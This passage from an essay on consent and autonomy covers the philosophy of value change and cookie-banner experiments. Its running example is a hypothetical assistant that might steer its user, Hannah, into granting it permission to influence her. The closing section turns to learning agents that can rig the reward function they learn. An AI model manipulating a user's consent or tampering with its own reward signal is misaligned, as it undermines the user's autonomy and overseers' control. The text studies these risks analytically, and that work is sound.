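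Mele's historical conditions for autonomy concern how a person came to have her values, and her own judgment doesn't settle whether she meets them. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other priorities, which she has thought through over many years. After failing to persuade Beth, their dean secretly hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values. The two women now share all the relevant attitudes, so they must be equally autonomous under a theory based only on present attitudes. Mele thinks this is wrong because Beth's new values came from a process that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, and she can't shed them.

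It is hard to side with the dean in this case, but influence through conversation is harder to judge than brainwashing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that historical accounts in general struggle to distinguish reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the notion of autonomy they are meant to explain. "Bypassing" is clear enough for a drug or a scalpel, but Hannah's assistant gave her reasons, and most of them were true. She did run more, and her back did improve. If she can still turn a switch off after thinking it over, Mele's conditions probably don't rule out any of the four settings. Someone could reply that choosing the moment when a person is least likely to think critically also bypasses her judgment. Perhaps it does, but then "bypassing" covers roughly what "manipulation" did, and people will disagree about the same cases.

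The encyclopedia describes a more drastic view, held by incompatibilists, that any cause beyond a person's control undermines her autonomy if it determines her motives, and that mind control only makes this easier to notice. On that view, if such causes determine everything people do, the assistant's influence on Hannah's settings undermines her autonomy no more than her upbringing did, and the permission rule has no autonomy left to protect.

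### Changes of value that a person determines herself

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, observes that AI systems may affect what people value, and asks which changes in values are legitimate. As with political institutions, legitimacy here depends on the process that produced the change, not on whether the new values are good.

In each of Ammann's cases, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens for weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system supplies one video after another. Ammann proposes that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person determined it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it along the way. Daniel's change does well by this measure, while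 Elsa's does badly even if she freely chose her first meetings with the cult. Finley's falls in between, partly because the platform's commercial interests shaped what it recommended.

Hannah's exercise switch is a little like Daniel's jazz. She had a bad back and some idea that running might help, and she could have stopped after any run. "Encourage longer use" is closer to Finley's case, since the company may earn more from it and Hannah had no such wish before the assistant raised the subject. Legitimacy comes in degrees on this view, so the view can describe the difference between the two switches better than a verdict of valid or void. It also draws attention to a feature engineers can build, a way to turn off each kind of influence at any point.

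The regress remains, however. A change is self-determined only if the self that could have stopped it was able to judge it, and the assistant may have influenced that self too. Ammann presents the proposal as a starting point and says self-determination alone doesn't settle every case.

One commenter doubted that the ability to turn back is always necessary, and compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Such a change might be acceptable if the person would endorse it both now and later, with much fuller knowledge. Ammann saw the appeal of this idea but wasn't sure that a person has a single better-informed version, or that anyone could find out what that version would accept. Ammann preferred to keep requiring the ability to turn back, even if that ruled out some good changes.

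Another commenter raised a problem very similar to gradual expansion, in which you are offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes you one percent more like a mass murderer and more willing to take the next pill. You could protect yourself with a legal agreement that restricts what your future self may do, but you would then have deliberately created a future self who disagrees with you about what they are allowed to do. The commenter did not know whether that would be legitimate.

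Hannah could make such an agreement in January by locking "challenge political views" in the off position for a year. On Ammann's measure, it counts in the lock's favor that she chose it, and against it that she could no longer change course. By June she wants the switch on. The assistant may have spent the spring making political argument sound like fun, in which case the lock is working as she intended. But she may instead have joined a reading group, met people who disagree with her and found that she likes it, and the lock would still keep the switch off.

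## How much the design of a cookie banner changes what people accept

The causal version of the regress argument depends on how many answers change when a company changes the way it asks. Several research groups have measured this for cookie banners.

### A week of randomized banners

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran the most realistic of these experiments. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and had them install a Chrome extension. When a participant first visited a website, the extension could show one of six cookie banners, chosen at random, in place of any banner the site had. Where possible, it passed the participant's answer on to the site, so the choice had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, from Facebook to little-known sites, and then browsed as usual for a week.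 The final sample of 563 people saw nearly 24,000 banners.

The baseline banner had one button to open the cookie settings, one to accept all cookies and one to reject all cookies that the site didn't strictly need. None was hidden or highlighted. People could also close any banner by clicking an X. They accepted all cookies on the baseline banner 65 percent of the time on the assigned sites and 61 percent of the time in their own browsing.

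The other five designs changed the order or color of the buttons, or moved one of them behind "settings". The table's first row gives the baseline percentages, and the other rows give the change from the baseline in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for the assigned sites and the second is for participants' own browsing.

| Design | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
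|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline share | 65 / 61 | 24 / 14 | 8 / 22 |
| "Reject" hidden, "accept" on top | +8.3 / +5.4 | −17.8 / −9.4 | +3.9 / +1.9 |
| "Accept" hidden, "reject" on top | −46.4 / −42.7 | +19.3 / +8.6 | +23.3 / +30.2 |
| "Accept" on top | +2.0 / +3.8 | −0.7 / −0.1 | −1.0 / −4.1 |
| "Reject" on top | +0.3 / +0.4 | +1.4 / +2.0 | −1.2 / −2.3 |
| "Accept" on top, other buttons gray | +3.5 / +3.1 | −1.7 / −1.6 | −1.2 / −2.0 |

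Most of the changes of two points or less could be due to chance. The introduction to the October 2025 text gives the effect of hiding "reject" in percent, but the regression results show it is in percentage points, so the effect is larger than the introduction suggests. On the assigned sites, refusals fell from 24 percent of answers to about 6 percent, a drop of roughly three quarters.

Fewer than half of those lost refusals turned into full acceptances. In the other cases, people closed the banner or allowed some cookies through the settings. Because this design also put "accept" on top, Farronato and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. In people's own browsing, hiding "reject" raised full acceptance by only 1.7 points, which could be chance, but it raised closing by 6 points. Most American websites treat a closed banner as acceptance, so a company that hides the "reject" button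 may be able to set cookies even for people who never click "accept".

Hiding "accept" had an even larger effect in percentage points, because more people had wanted that button, but the proportional effects were similar. On the assigned sites, one extra click deterred 74 percent of the people who would have refused and 71 percent of those who would have accepted. Opening the settings took about four seconds. Evidently, most people in both groups would give their preferred answer only if it was easy.

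Order and color mattered much less. Putting "accept" on top raised acceptance by 3.8 points in people's own browsing, and graying out the other buttons had no measurable further effect.

Farronato and colleagues also report that the share of participants who gave different answers on different websites rose from 30.8 percent to 68.9 percent once the designs varied. Some of this increase may come from counting more answers per person rather than from the designs, because only about one banner in six had the baseline design, which gave people fewer chances to contradict themselves on that design alone.

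### What people think closing a banner does

In their own browsing, people were more likely to close the baseline banner without choosing than to reject cookies. At the end of the study, 52.2 percent of participants said closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, 21.7 percent said it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. Since American sites usually collect cookies when someone closes the banner, many people had given permission when they thought they had refused it.

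Yet fewer than 4 percent of the participants were unsure what cookies do, and most could name a benefit and a drawback of sharing data. So a person can understand a permission well and still be wrong about whether she has given it. Hannah could easily make the same mistake if her assistant showed a consent screen during a chat and recorded "on" when she swiped it away. The permission rule prevents this by counting only explicit choices.

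To compare policies, Farronato and colleagues built a model of how people choose. Each person places some value θ on accepting all cookies, with the value of rejecting them set at zero, and any extra click makes an option less attractive. For someone who believes with probability ρ that closing the banner means accepting, the expected value of closing it is ρθ, plus a term for people's general inclination to close banners. People in the model act on this belief, but the site's actual default determines whether closing the banner accepts or rejects cookies.

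The data fitted a population of three types. "Acceptors", 45 percent of users, gain 2.66 on the model's scale from accepting cookies and lose 2.90 from an extra click. "Discerners", 37 percent, gain 1.21 from accepting and lose 1.66 from a click, and are more willing to choose particular categories. For both types, the loss from a click is larger than the gain from accepting everything. "Rejectors", 18 percent, lose 4.96 from sharing data and 2.65 from a click, so only they care more about the choice than about the extra click.

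Farronato and colleagues converted these values into dollars by pricing the time a click takes at each person's approximate hourly wage. They started from the most common American design, which hides "reject" and treats closing the banner as acceptance. Showing all the options, while still treating closing as acceptance, made the average user better off by about $0.60 a week. Making sure people knew what closing did added another $0.20.

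Showing all the options and treating a closed banner as a rejection, which is the European norm, was almost as good for participants on average. They were about $0.07 a week worse off than under the accept default, because most preferred to share their data. But the rejectors were about $1 a week better off. The accept default, which Farronato and colleagues call optimal, therefore suits the majority at the expense of the people who mind sharing most. The permission rule would forbid that default even if the average gain were much larger, since closing a banner is not an authorization.

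The paper's description of its model gives 52 percent as the share of people who believe that closing the banner means accepting, which reverses the survey result. This is probably a slip in the text, because the paper's explanation of the results fits the survey. If the calculation contained the same reversal, the estimates for the defaults would be unreliable.

### One choice for every website

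Letting people choose once in their browser, which then applied that choice to every site, produced by far the largest gain. It was worth $3.70 a week more than the best banner, even when everyone understood that banner's default. Nearly all of the gain was saved time. People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each baseline banner in their own browsing and visited 53 websites a week, so a banner on every site would take about $4 worth of their time a week at the average American wage.

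The result doesn't depend much on the wage. Lin (2026) calculates in a revised version of *Designing Consent* that the browser setting would still be the best option unless people valued their time at less than about $3.10 an hour. The result also matches participants' stated preferences. In the original survey, 62.4 percent preferred a tool that answered all banners for them, and 13.4 percent preferred to answer each site separately.

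These estimates mostly reflect the nuisance of being asked, which has little to do with whether a permission is valid. In the model, imposing either answer on everyone without asking leaves the average user better off than the best banner does, by about $2 a week if the browser rejects all cookies and nearly $3 if it accepts them all. Hannah has one page with four switches, so a single choice would save her very little time unless the assistant kept bringing the page up.

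The percentage gains also call for caution, and the dollar differences are safer to use. In a summary of the May 2026 version, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) say browser-level controls improve welfare 150 percent more than banning manipulative designs. A percentage like this depends on where the model sets zero, but according to the earlier text, the model can only estimate differences between policies.

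Jin (2026) raised another difficulty in a discussion of *Designing Consent* at a Federal Trade Commission conference. Websites might get around a browser-level choice with new pop-ups or by fingerprinting, recognizing a device by its technical characteristics instead of a cookie. Jin noted that this had happened after Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people. The model assumes that websites respect the browser setting, that the setting's design isn't manipulative, and that everybody answers it.

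### Whether people accept because they want to

In their slides for the same conference, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) concluded that many consumers are "happy to accept cookies". Jin was surprised that 61 to 65 percent accepted everything when nothing made it hard to refuse, and asked whether this was too high compared with what people say about privacy in general surveys. People might also accept because they fear the site will work badly if they refuse, rather than because they want what the cookies provide.

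Participants' explanations support both views. Of those who accepted, 38.6 percent mentioned trust in the website, 21.9 percent said it was easier, and 17.6 percent wanted the site to work well. Those who wanted the site to work well may include people with the fear that Jin describes. Accepting because it was easier is hard to read as a wish to share data.

Participants were also about 7 points more likely to accept cookies on sites they normally visited, which is about the same increase as hiding "reject" produced. Hannah is likewise familiar with her assistant, having used it for a year. She may have good reasons to trust it, but that trust makes her more likely to say yes even before the company designs anything.

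People chose individual categories in only 3 percent of answers to the baseline banner. Among people who made such selections, 83 percent allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, but only 7 percent allowed them for selecting and delivering advertisements. This group is unusual, so we can't assume that everyone else would choose the same way, but some of the people who clicked "accept all" probably agreed to advertising cookies only because one button covered everything. Hannah's page has no such button, and adding one would make her record a poorer guide to which kinds of influence she wanted.

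Jin also asked whether people's preferences would change if regulators banned manipulative designs, and thought they could shift in either direction. A week-long experiment can't answer this, because participants had used the web for years before they saw the baseline banner, and some may have learned that refusing is usually a waste of time.

Lin's revision adds a fall 2025 survey that makes it less likely that the results arose because the study attracted people who don't care about privacy. The survey compared 320 of the original participants with 471 other Americans and 471 people in the European Union. All three groups gave similar answers about how much privacy mattered to them. Across the groups, 95.3 percent preferred a banner with a visible "reject" button to one that hid it, so people can evidently dislike a hidden button and still accept cookies most of the time.

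### Larger effects in earlier studies

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues first looked at the banners websites were using. They ran a program over the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom and collected banner designs from five leading suppliers, whose banners appeared on 680 of the sites. They then checked the designs against three minimal conditions drawn from European law: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 percent of the 680 sites met all three.

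Half of the sites had no button for rejecting everything, and about a third treated actions such as scrolling or just visiting the page as consent. Since the program couldn't judge colors or wording, Nouwens and colleagues regard 11.8 percent as an upper limit on how many sites complied with the law. These figures are from September 2019 and don't describe today's web, but they show that companies very often made it hard to refuse when they could design the question themselves.

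The same group then tested eight designs on 40 people in the United States, mostly students or graduates, whose browsers showed a pop-up on every fourth page address they visited. Removing "reject all" from the pop-up's first page raised the probability of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. That is about three times the rise Farronato and colleagues found on the assigned sites and four times the rise they found in ordinary browsing.

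Two differences between the studies probably account for much of this gap. People in the smaller study refused more often, choosing "reject all" in 34 percent of their answers across all the designs, so more of them could change their answer when the button disappeared. Farronato and colleagues' banners also had an X, so people who couldn't find "reject" could quickly close them, whereas half of the smaller study's pop-ups in this comparison blocked the page until the person answered. Nouwens and colleagues also recruited only 40 people, partly through one researcher's personal network, so the true effect could differ noticeably from 22 points.

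Blocking the page with the pop-up made no difference to the answers people gave, but they ignored nonblocking pop-ups much more often. Showing detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points, though people rarely used those choices to make their own selection. Only 17 of 1,280 answers permitted specific purposes or companies without using a button to switch them all on.

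*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The first, which ran for 19 days in late 2018, tested the banner's position, and visitors responded most when it was in the lower left of the screen. The second varied the number of choices and whether any were preselected. Acceptance rose from 0.16 percent to 83.55 percent when the options were preselected, according to a summary by Nouwens and colleagues.

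That effect is by far the largest in this literature. A visitor who pressed the button to dismiss the banner accepted everything if the boxes were ticked in advance and nothing if they were empty. Either way, the visitor may have wanted only to read the page, so the result doesn't show that preselection persuaded four visitors in five to share their data.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl et al., 2021) describes two experiments. The first, conducted online with 228 people, tested preselected answers, visual emphasis and obstruction, all favoring consent. Most participants agreed to every request whatever the design, which seems at first to contradict the earlier findings. In the second experiment, with 255 people, the designs favored privacy instead, and the preselected answers and obstruction moved many people toward refusing.

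The first experiment could show little effect, because most people would have agreed anyway. In the second, many people's answers could change. A habit of pressing whatever button ends the request fastest would produce both results. It would also fit Farronato and colleagues' finding that hiding "accept" changed far more answers than hiding "reject".

### When people learn what they agreed to

Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, asked people afterward what they thought of their choices. In January 2019 they had 150 students, mostly first-year computer scientists at universities in Austria and Germany, look for a flight on a mock travel website. A cookie dialog appeared first. The control group saw three purposes with empty boxes and a button to confirm their selection. Another group saw the same dialog plus a yellow button reading "Select all and confirm".

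The yellow button changed the share of people who agreed to everything, or to nothing, by about 20 points. Machuletz and Böhme call it a default button, though it had no effect unless someone clicked it. The control group had no button for accepting everything in one click, so the difference doesn't show that color has a strong effect. A third group saw the yellow button on a banner with only one purpose. Across the two groups that had the button, 55 people clicked it, including 19 who had also ticked at least one box. Some of those 19 may have thought they were confirming their own selection.

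Students who saw the yellow button with the three purposes remembered their choice less accurately than the control group. After Machuletz and Böhme told them what they had agreed to, their regret rose significantly, and they rated the website as more deceptive than the control group did. The control group's regret rose too, but not by enough to rule out chance. A general lack of knowledge about cookies is unlikely to explain much of this, since 68 percent of participants could correctly explain what a cookie is.

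This is close to Christman's test, in which Hannah would see how each switch came to be on. The students learned only what they had agreed to, and that alone made some of them regret it. But they were judging a single click from a few minutes earlier, while Hannah would be judging a year of influence.

The setting also limits the result. The students were in a lecture hall, using a mock-up website to find a flight, and had little reason to care about the cookies until they answered a questionnaire about them. But most people who see a real cookie banner are also trying to do something else.

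### How much of a yes comes from the design

Across these studies, obstruction and defaults have large effects and color has a small one. Farronato and colleagues report that Utz and colleagues also found very little effect from highlighting an option. The exact figures vary with how many people would have refused anyway, what other ways out the banner offers, and how used people are to clicking "agree". Without any deliberate push, the acceptance rate ranges from 61 percent in ordinary browsing to 83 percent in a laboratory study by Bielova and colleagues.

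The causal version of the regress argument is strong for some designs and weak for others. A company that only chooses the order of the buttons controls a few percent of answers. If it can also decide whether closing the screen counts as acceptance, or tick boxes in advance, it may control most of them.

The effect of obstruction on explicit permissions falls between these extremes. On the assigned sites, about 73 percent of people accepted all cookies when the banner hid "reject", compared with 65 percent at baseline. If hiding the button didn't cause anyone to reject who would otherwise have accepted, it produced about one in nine of those acceptances. This counts against a strict reading of the regress, on which this kind of influence invalidates every authorization, because that reading would also void the other eight acceptances, which people would have given anyway.

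An auditor can't tell which of the nine was different, though, because the stored record is the same for all of them and the experiments show only how many answers changed. The auditor could estimate how many permissions depended on the design by comparing the company's screen with one that had a visible "no" button. Hannah's consent settings would still show "on", and the comparison would give only a probability that her permission depended on the design.

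The permission rule would remove part of the problem. In ordinary browsing, hiding "reject" mainly led people to close the banner, and under the rule, closing the screen leaves every switch off. A company that wanted more permissions would have a reason to remove the close button, as in the blocking pop-ups that Nouwens and colleagues tested. Letting Hannah dismiss the question easily, and counting dismissal as no, would therefore protect her better than any rule about button colors.

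It's harder to say how far these numbers apply to her. Obstruction would probably work less well on her, since she has more reason than a website visitor to spend four seconds on her answer. But an assistant would also have methods that the experiments didn't test. Farronato and colleagues chose a design at random the first time a person visited each site, so they didn't test what happens when the same company asks again after a refusal. They also didn't test banners timed to appear when the person was likely to agree.

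They also left out persuasive wording, because a request can be phrased in so many ways that testing them would have required more participants. Utz and colleagues found that technical language had only a minor effect, but they compared short, fixed texts. Apple's tracking request, whose wording discourages sharing, had an acceptance rate of around 44 percent in 2024, well below the rates for neutral cookie banners. Farronato and colleagues suspect that part of this gap exists because phones hold more sensitive data, such as location, so the gap doesn't show the effect of wording alone.

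## Whether any way of asking is neutral

If a consent screen had no influence on people's answers, the regress would stop there, because Hannah's yes would need no earlier permission. A company might try to build such a screen with plain wording and two identical buttons, and call it neutral. That could mean several things:

- Equal effort: every answer takes the same number of clicks, on buttons of the same size and color.
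- No effect: people answer as they would have if nothing about the screen had influenced them.
- Match: people's answers agree with what they want.

An auditor can check for equal effort by looking at the screen. To check the other two, the auditor would have to know what people would otherwise have answered, or what they really want. An experiment in France shows that a screen with equal effort doesn't always have the other two properties.

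### Six banners in France

Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, tested six cookie banners on 3,947 people for the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The participants thought they were doing market research. They visited three invented online shops, which the researchers described as real, and looked up a fact about a product in each, such as a speaker's battery life. Each shop showed a cookie banner that they had to answer before they could continue.

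All six banners had the same main text. The even-handed banner followed the CNIL's recommendations, with "Accept all" and "Decline all" on matching buttons. Another hid "Decline all" behind a link for customizing the choice. A third highlighted the "accept" button, and a fourth highlighted the "decline" button. The fifth kept the matching buttons but labeled them "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked". The last used traffic-light colors and symbols such as a shield to present refusal as the safer choice.

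Each participant saw one randomly chosen design in the first two shops. In the third shop, everyone saw the even-handed banner. The table shows the percentage of people who refused cookies or customized their choice (nearly all of this group refused) and the percentage who later said they were satisfied with their first choice.

| Banner in the first two shops | Refused or customized, first shop | Refused or customized, third shop | Satisfied with first choice |
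|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 17 | 19 | 54 |
| "Decline" hidden | 4 | 10 | 44 |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18 | 20 | 55 |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34 | 30 | 58 |
| Labels mention tracking | 47 | 36 | 64 |
| Traffic-light colors | 38 | 27 | 64 |

The even-handed banner and the one that mentioned tracking required the same effort and differed only in the words on the buttons, yet the second produced 30 points more refusals. It isn't obvious which words are neutral, since "Accept all" doesn't mention tracking and "Accept to be tracked" leaves out that some of the cookies let the site show videos. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) give a medical example of the same difficulty in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*. Patients are far more likely to agree to a procedure if they hear that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 percent are dead.

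Highlighting "accept" made no measurable difference, which agrees with the small effects of color in other banner experiments. But highlighting "decline" doubled refusals. Two earlier studies with far fewer people had found no reliable effect. Bielova and colleagues suggest that habit explains the difference between the two buttons. Half of the people who accepted said they did so out of habit, and highlighting a button people were going to press anyway changes little. If this is right, the effect of a color depends partly on the screens people have seen before.

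The even-handed banner also matched people's wishes poorly. In a survey after the third shop, 31 percent of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data under any circumstances, and another 17 percent said they were comfortable only if they knew how it would be used. Bielova and colleagues therefore expected between 31 and 48 percent to refuse or customize if their choices reflected their preferences. Only 17 percent did on the even-handed banner. If the people who saw that banner had the same preferences as the survey participants overall, at least 14 percent of them accepted cookies despite being uncomfortable sharing any data.

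All three banners that pushed people toward refusing produced results within the expected range. This doesn't show that they were neutral in the sense of matching each person's choice to their preference, because the percentages could agree even if the wrong people refused. The CNIL staff and outside experts who helped select these designs rated them partly on how much they might raise refusals, so other designs could have overshot the range.

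It is also doubtful that the survey measured what people wanted in the shops. People risked nothing by saying they disliked sharing data, whereas 35 percent of those who accepted feared they would otherwise be unable to use the site. A person can dislike sharing data and still prefer it to losing access.

### The same banner after different histories

The results from the third shop matter most for Hannah. Everyone there saw the same even-handed banner, but the banners they had seen earlier were randomly assigned. Of those who had seen two banners that hid "decline", 10 percent refused or customized, compared with 19 percent of those who had seen only even-handed banners and 36 percent of those whose earlier banners had mentioned tracking. An auditor who inspected the third banner would have found nothing wrong with it.

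Much of the original effect remained in the third shop. The labels that mentioned tracking raised refusals by 30 points in the first shop and by 17 points in the third. Hiding "decline" lowered refusals by 13 points in the first shop and by 9 points in the third.

A fair final question doesn't undo earlier steering, because people bring their habits and beliefs to it. In the group with the hidden button, clicking "accept" had already let people into two shops, so they had little reason to read the third banner. Bielova and colleagues report in the study's 2023 supplement that only 27 percent of this group remembered whether the banners had been similar or different. Many of them may not have noticed that they now had a "decline" button.

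The people who saw the labels about tracking may have learned what accepting meant and remembered it when the labels no longer showed it. A lasting effect is therefore not always bad, but an auditor would have to look at the earlier screens as well as the last one to tell a useful lesson from a bad habit.

The experiment took about seven minutes on average, so it shows only that the effect can last for minutes. Bielova and colleagues say their figures are probably close to the upper limit for any lasting effect, because they measured so soon. The participants were visiting fictitious shops for a small payment and may have cared little about the cookies. But Hannah's assistant could talk to her until just before the consent screen appears, and it has had a year to influence her, rather than just two banners.

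The people who saw only even-handed banners had already spent years clicking through real ones, many of which made refusal difficult. Bielova and colleagues suspect this is partly why so few of them refused. If so, earlier steering affected the answers of every group in the study.

### Stated prices and the list they come from

In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) measured how the design of a question changes the value people put on their privacy. They asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for data such as their posts or list of friends. Participants answered yes or no to each price on a list, then typed an exact figure. A lottery made some of the sales real, at a randomly drawn price, so participants whose prices fell within the range of possible offers did best by answering honestly.

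Lin and Strulov-Shlain randomly preselected "yes", preselected "no" or left the answers blank, and randomly used a list of prices from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. Compared with a preselected "yes", blank answers raised the average price people wanted by 11.8 percent, and a preselected "no" raised it by 22.1 percent. The average was 37.4 percent lower with the $0 to $50 list than with the $50 to $100 list, even though the participants had practiced typing figures outside the list's range.

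A list of prices has to start and end somewhere, so it may not be neutral even when the answers are left blank. A designer who tried to correct for the effect of the range would find that it works in two directions. In a 2023 draft, Lin and Strulov-Shlain report that with the list of lower prices, refusals to sell at any price rose from 15.5 to 21.2 percent of answers, while many other people asked for less.

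The draft explains the problem with a formula, ṽ = f(v₀; θ), where v₀ is the price a person would name if the presentation didn't influence her, θ is the choice architecture, and ṽ is the price she actually names. Only ṽ is observable. Lin and Strulov-Shlain point out that the person doesn't know v₀ either, so Hannah couldn't tell an auditor what she would have answered on a screen that didn't influence her.

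But the prices also varied sensibly with the data. People wanted about $29 more for their list of friends than for their survey answers, and more for several years of posts than for a month. So an answer can depend heavily on the design and still reveal something about what the person wants. If Hannah turns on "encourage exercise" and leaves "challenge political views" off on the same screen, the difference between the two answers may be more informative than either answer alone.

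Lin and Strulov-Shlain describe their experiment as a proof of concept, and requests for permission to influence someone don't come with a price list. So the figures are mainly useful as evidence that people's answers depend on how the question is designed, even when they have a reason to be honest.

### Whether designers can avoid influencing people

In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argue that someone who sets up a choice for others often can't avoid influencing it. In their cafeteria example, some food has to come first, whatever the director wants. If customers' preferences depend on how the food is arranged, "the starting point cannot be selected by asking what people choose".

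Thaler and Sunstein consider requiring everyone to choose another design with its own effect, even though it seems to avoid the problem. When employers required employees to decide about a retirement plan, more joined than when they had to sign up on their own initiative, but fewer than when enrollment was automatic. Some people would also rather not have to choose.

This argument works well for the order of the switches on Hannah's page. It doesn't excuse a hidden "no" button or a request timed for a bad evening, because the company can easily avoid both. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, also allows for this distinction. He holds that every website's design affects choices, but that designers can still aim for some kinds of neutrality, for example between political views. He also largely accepts Chris Mills's argument that a design threatens autonomy much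 less if it is public and people can easily opt out.

Thaler and Sunstein assume that nobody would want the cafeteria director to arrange the food at random, since the director could arrange it for the customers' benefit. Random order makes more sense on a consent screen, where the company is not supposed to decide which answer is better for Hannah. If each user sees the switches in a random order, a switch's position will still affect some answers, but the company can't use it to get more permissions. The permission rule would not require authorization for this effect, just as it would not for the effect of alphabetical order. Wording is harder to randomize, since someone has to write every version.

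### Judging a design by the approval it produces

If every design influences people, perhaps we can at least ask whether they approve of the result. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein wanted to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objected that they used this phrase in two senses. Sunstein replied in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) by separating easy cases from hard ones.

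In one of the easy cases, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. In another, Ted wants to stop smoking, and the disturbing pictures on cigarette packs help him quit. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterward. Hannah's exercise reminders could be like this if she already wanted to run more.

The hard cases involve people with no settled preference. Mary is automatically enrolled in a cheap, basic health plan and is happy with it, but she would have been just as happy with an expensive, comprehensive one if that had been the default. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He agrees if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Since Mary and Thomas approve either way, their approval can't determine which design to use.

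Sunstein accepts this but thinks people's judgment is still useful, because it rules out any design that leaves them unhappy. To choose among the rest, a designer could investigate people's welfare directly or find out what well-informed people pick when they must make an active choice. Sunstein also recognizes that relying on approval the design itself produced is uncomfortable, and mentions the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

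Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, answered that even this approval may not last. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation after his doctor emphasizes the benefits. Shortly before surgery, he reads a website that emphasizes the risks and wishes he had refused. His judgment depends on the context, so it can't tell us in which context he should choose. His latent preferences, the ones he would reveal if he made no errors, could settle this only if they stayed the same in every context, and Sugden sees no good psychological reason to think that people have such preferences.

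Their exchange contains an example of the problem. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70 percent said they did. But the question opened with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, which Sugden pointed out was a classic nudge.

Sugden's objection is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to Hannah. Thomas can come across another view by chance, but an assistant that talks to Hannah every day can keep providing the context in which she approves. Still, the website example suggests a check. Someone could show Hannah the best case for a switch and, a few days later, the best case against it, and ask for her answer each time. If her answer stays the same, how the question was presented probably doesn't explain it. If it changes, it is unclear which answer to trust, and it would be safer to leave the switch off.

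In the French experiment, after a survey about data sharing, 64 percent of the people who had seen the labels about tracking were satisfied with their first choice, compared with 54 percent of those who had seen the even-handed banner. Across all the banners, 78 percent of those who had declined were satisfied, but only 48 percent of those who had accepted. From these two rates alone, one would expect about 62 percent of the people who saw the tracking labels to be satisfied and 53 percent of those who saw the even-handed banner, so almost all of the difference comes from more people refusing when they saw the labels. People may really have been happier to refuse, or the survey may have made refusing seem like the better answer.

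### Equal effort as a standard

Equal effort can still be a useful standard even if every screen has some effect. Two auditors can count clicks and compare buttons without agreeing on a theory of manipulation or knowing what Hannah wants. The standard also rules out obstruction, one of the most powerful techniques in the banner experiments. In France, people who refused despite the hidden button took up to 17 seconds. The CNIL already asks websites to make refusing as simple as accepting.

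However, the standard needs to cover repeated requests as well as the design of a single screen. If the assistant may ask again a week after every no, Hannah would have to answer about 52 times a year to keep refusing but only once to agree, even if the two buttons were identical. To make the effort equal, a no would have to last as long as a yes.

Wording needs a separate standard, because a company that writes its own labels could meet the equal-effort standard and still change many of the answers. The wording standard could at least require the company to state what each answer allows. Hannah would then choose between "let the assistant try to change my political views" and "don't let it try", instead of between "personalize my experience" and "not now". The clearer labels would influence her too, but they would also tell her what she was agreeing to.

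The permission rule itself departs from equal effort, because every switch stays off if Hannah does nothing. The page needs some default, and the two possible mistakes are not equally serious. If a switch is off when she would want it on, she misses some reminders and can turn it on whenever she thinks of it. If it is on when she would want it off, the assistant may influence her in ways that make her less likely to turn it off. This is a good reason to prefer "off", but it relies on someone judging, before Hannah sees the page, which mistake is worse.

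## When a system gains by changing its own permissions

In the banner experiments, people chose every design. A company could instead let software try different consent screens and keep whichever earns the most. If a yes raises the software's score, steering users toward yes raises it too, even if no one at the company intended this. Several machine learning papers analyze this situation mathematically and identify which ways of learning from people allow a system to steer them.

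### Learning a goal from someone the learner can affect

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can under a rule called its reward function. Good reward functions are hard to write, so programmers often have the agent learn part of the rule from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent can raise its total by doing well under the rule it has learned, or by influencing which rule it learns.

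Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is the easier career, so the banker's reward function yields 10 points and the doctor's yields 1. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say:

- Uninfluenceable: the parents agree with each other, and the child doesn't know which career they favor. Asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled.
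- Riggable: the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the career.
- Unriggable but influenceable: each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the answer.

To define these terms, let a history h be everything the agent has done and observed, and let R be a reward function. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function after each complete history. The process is uninfluenceable if it has the form

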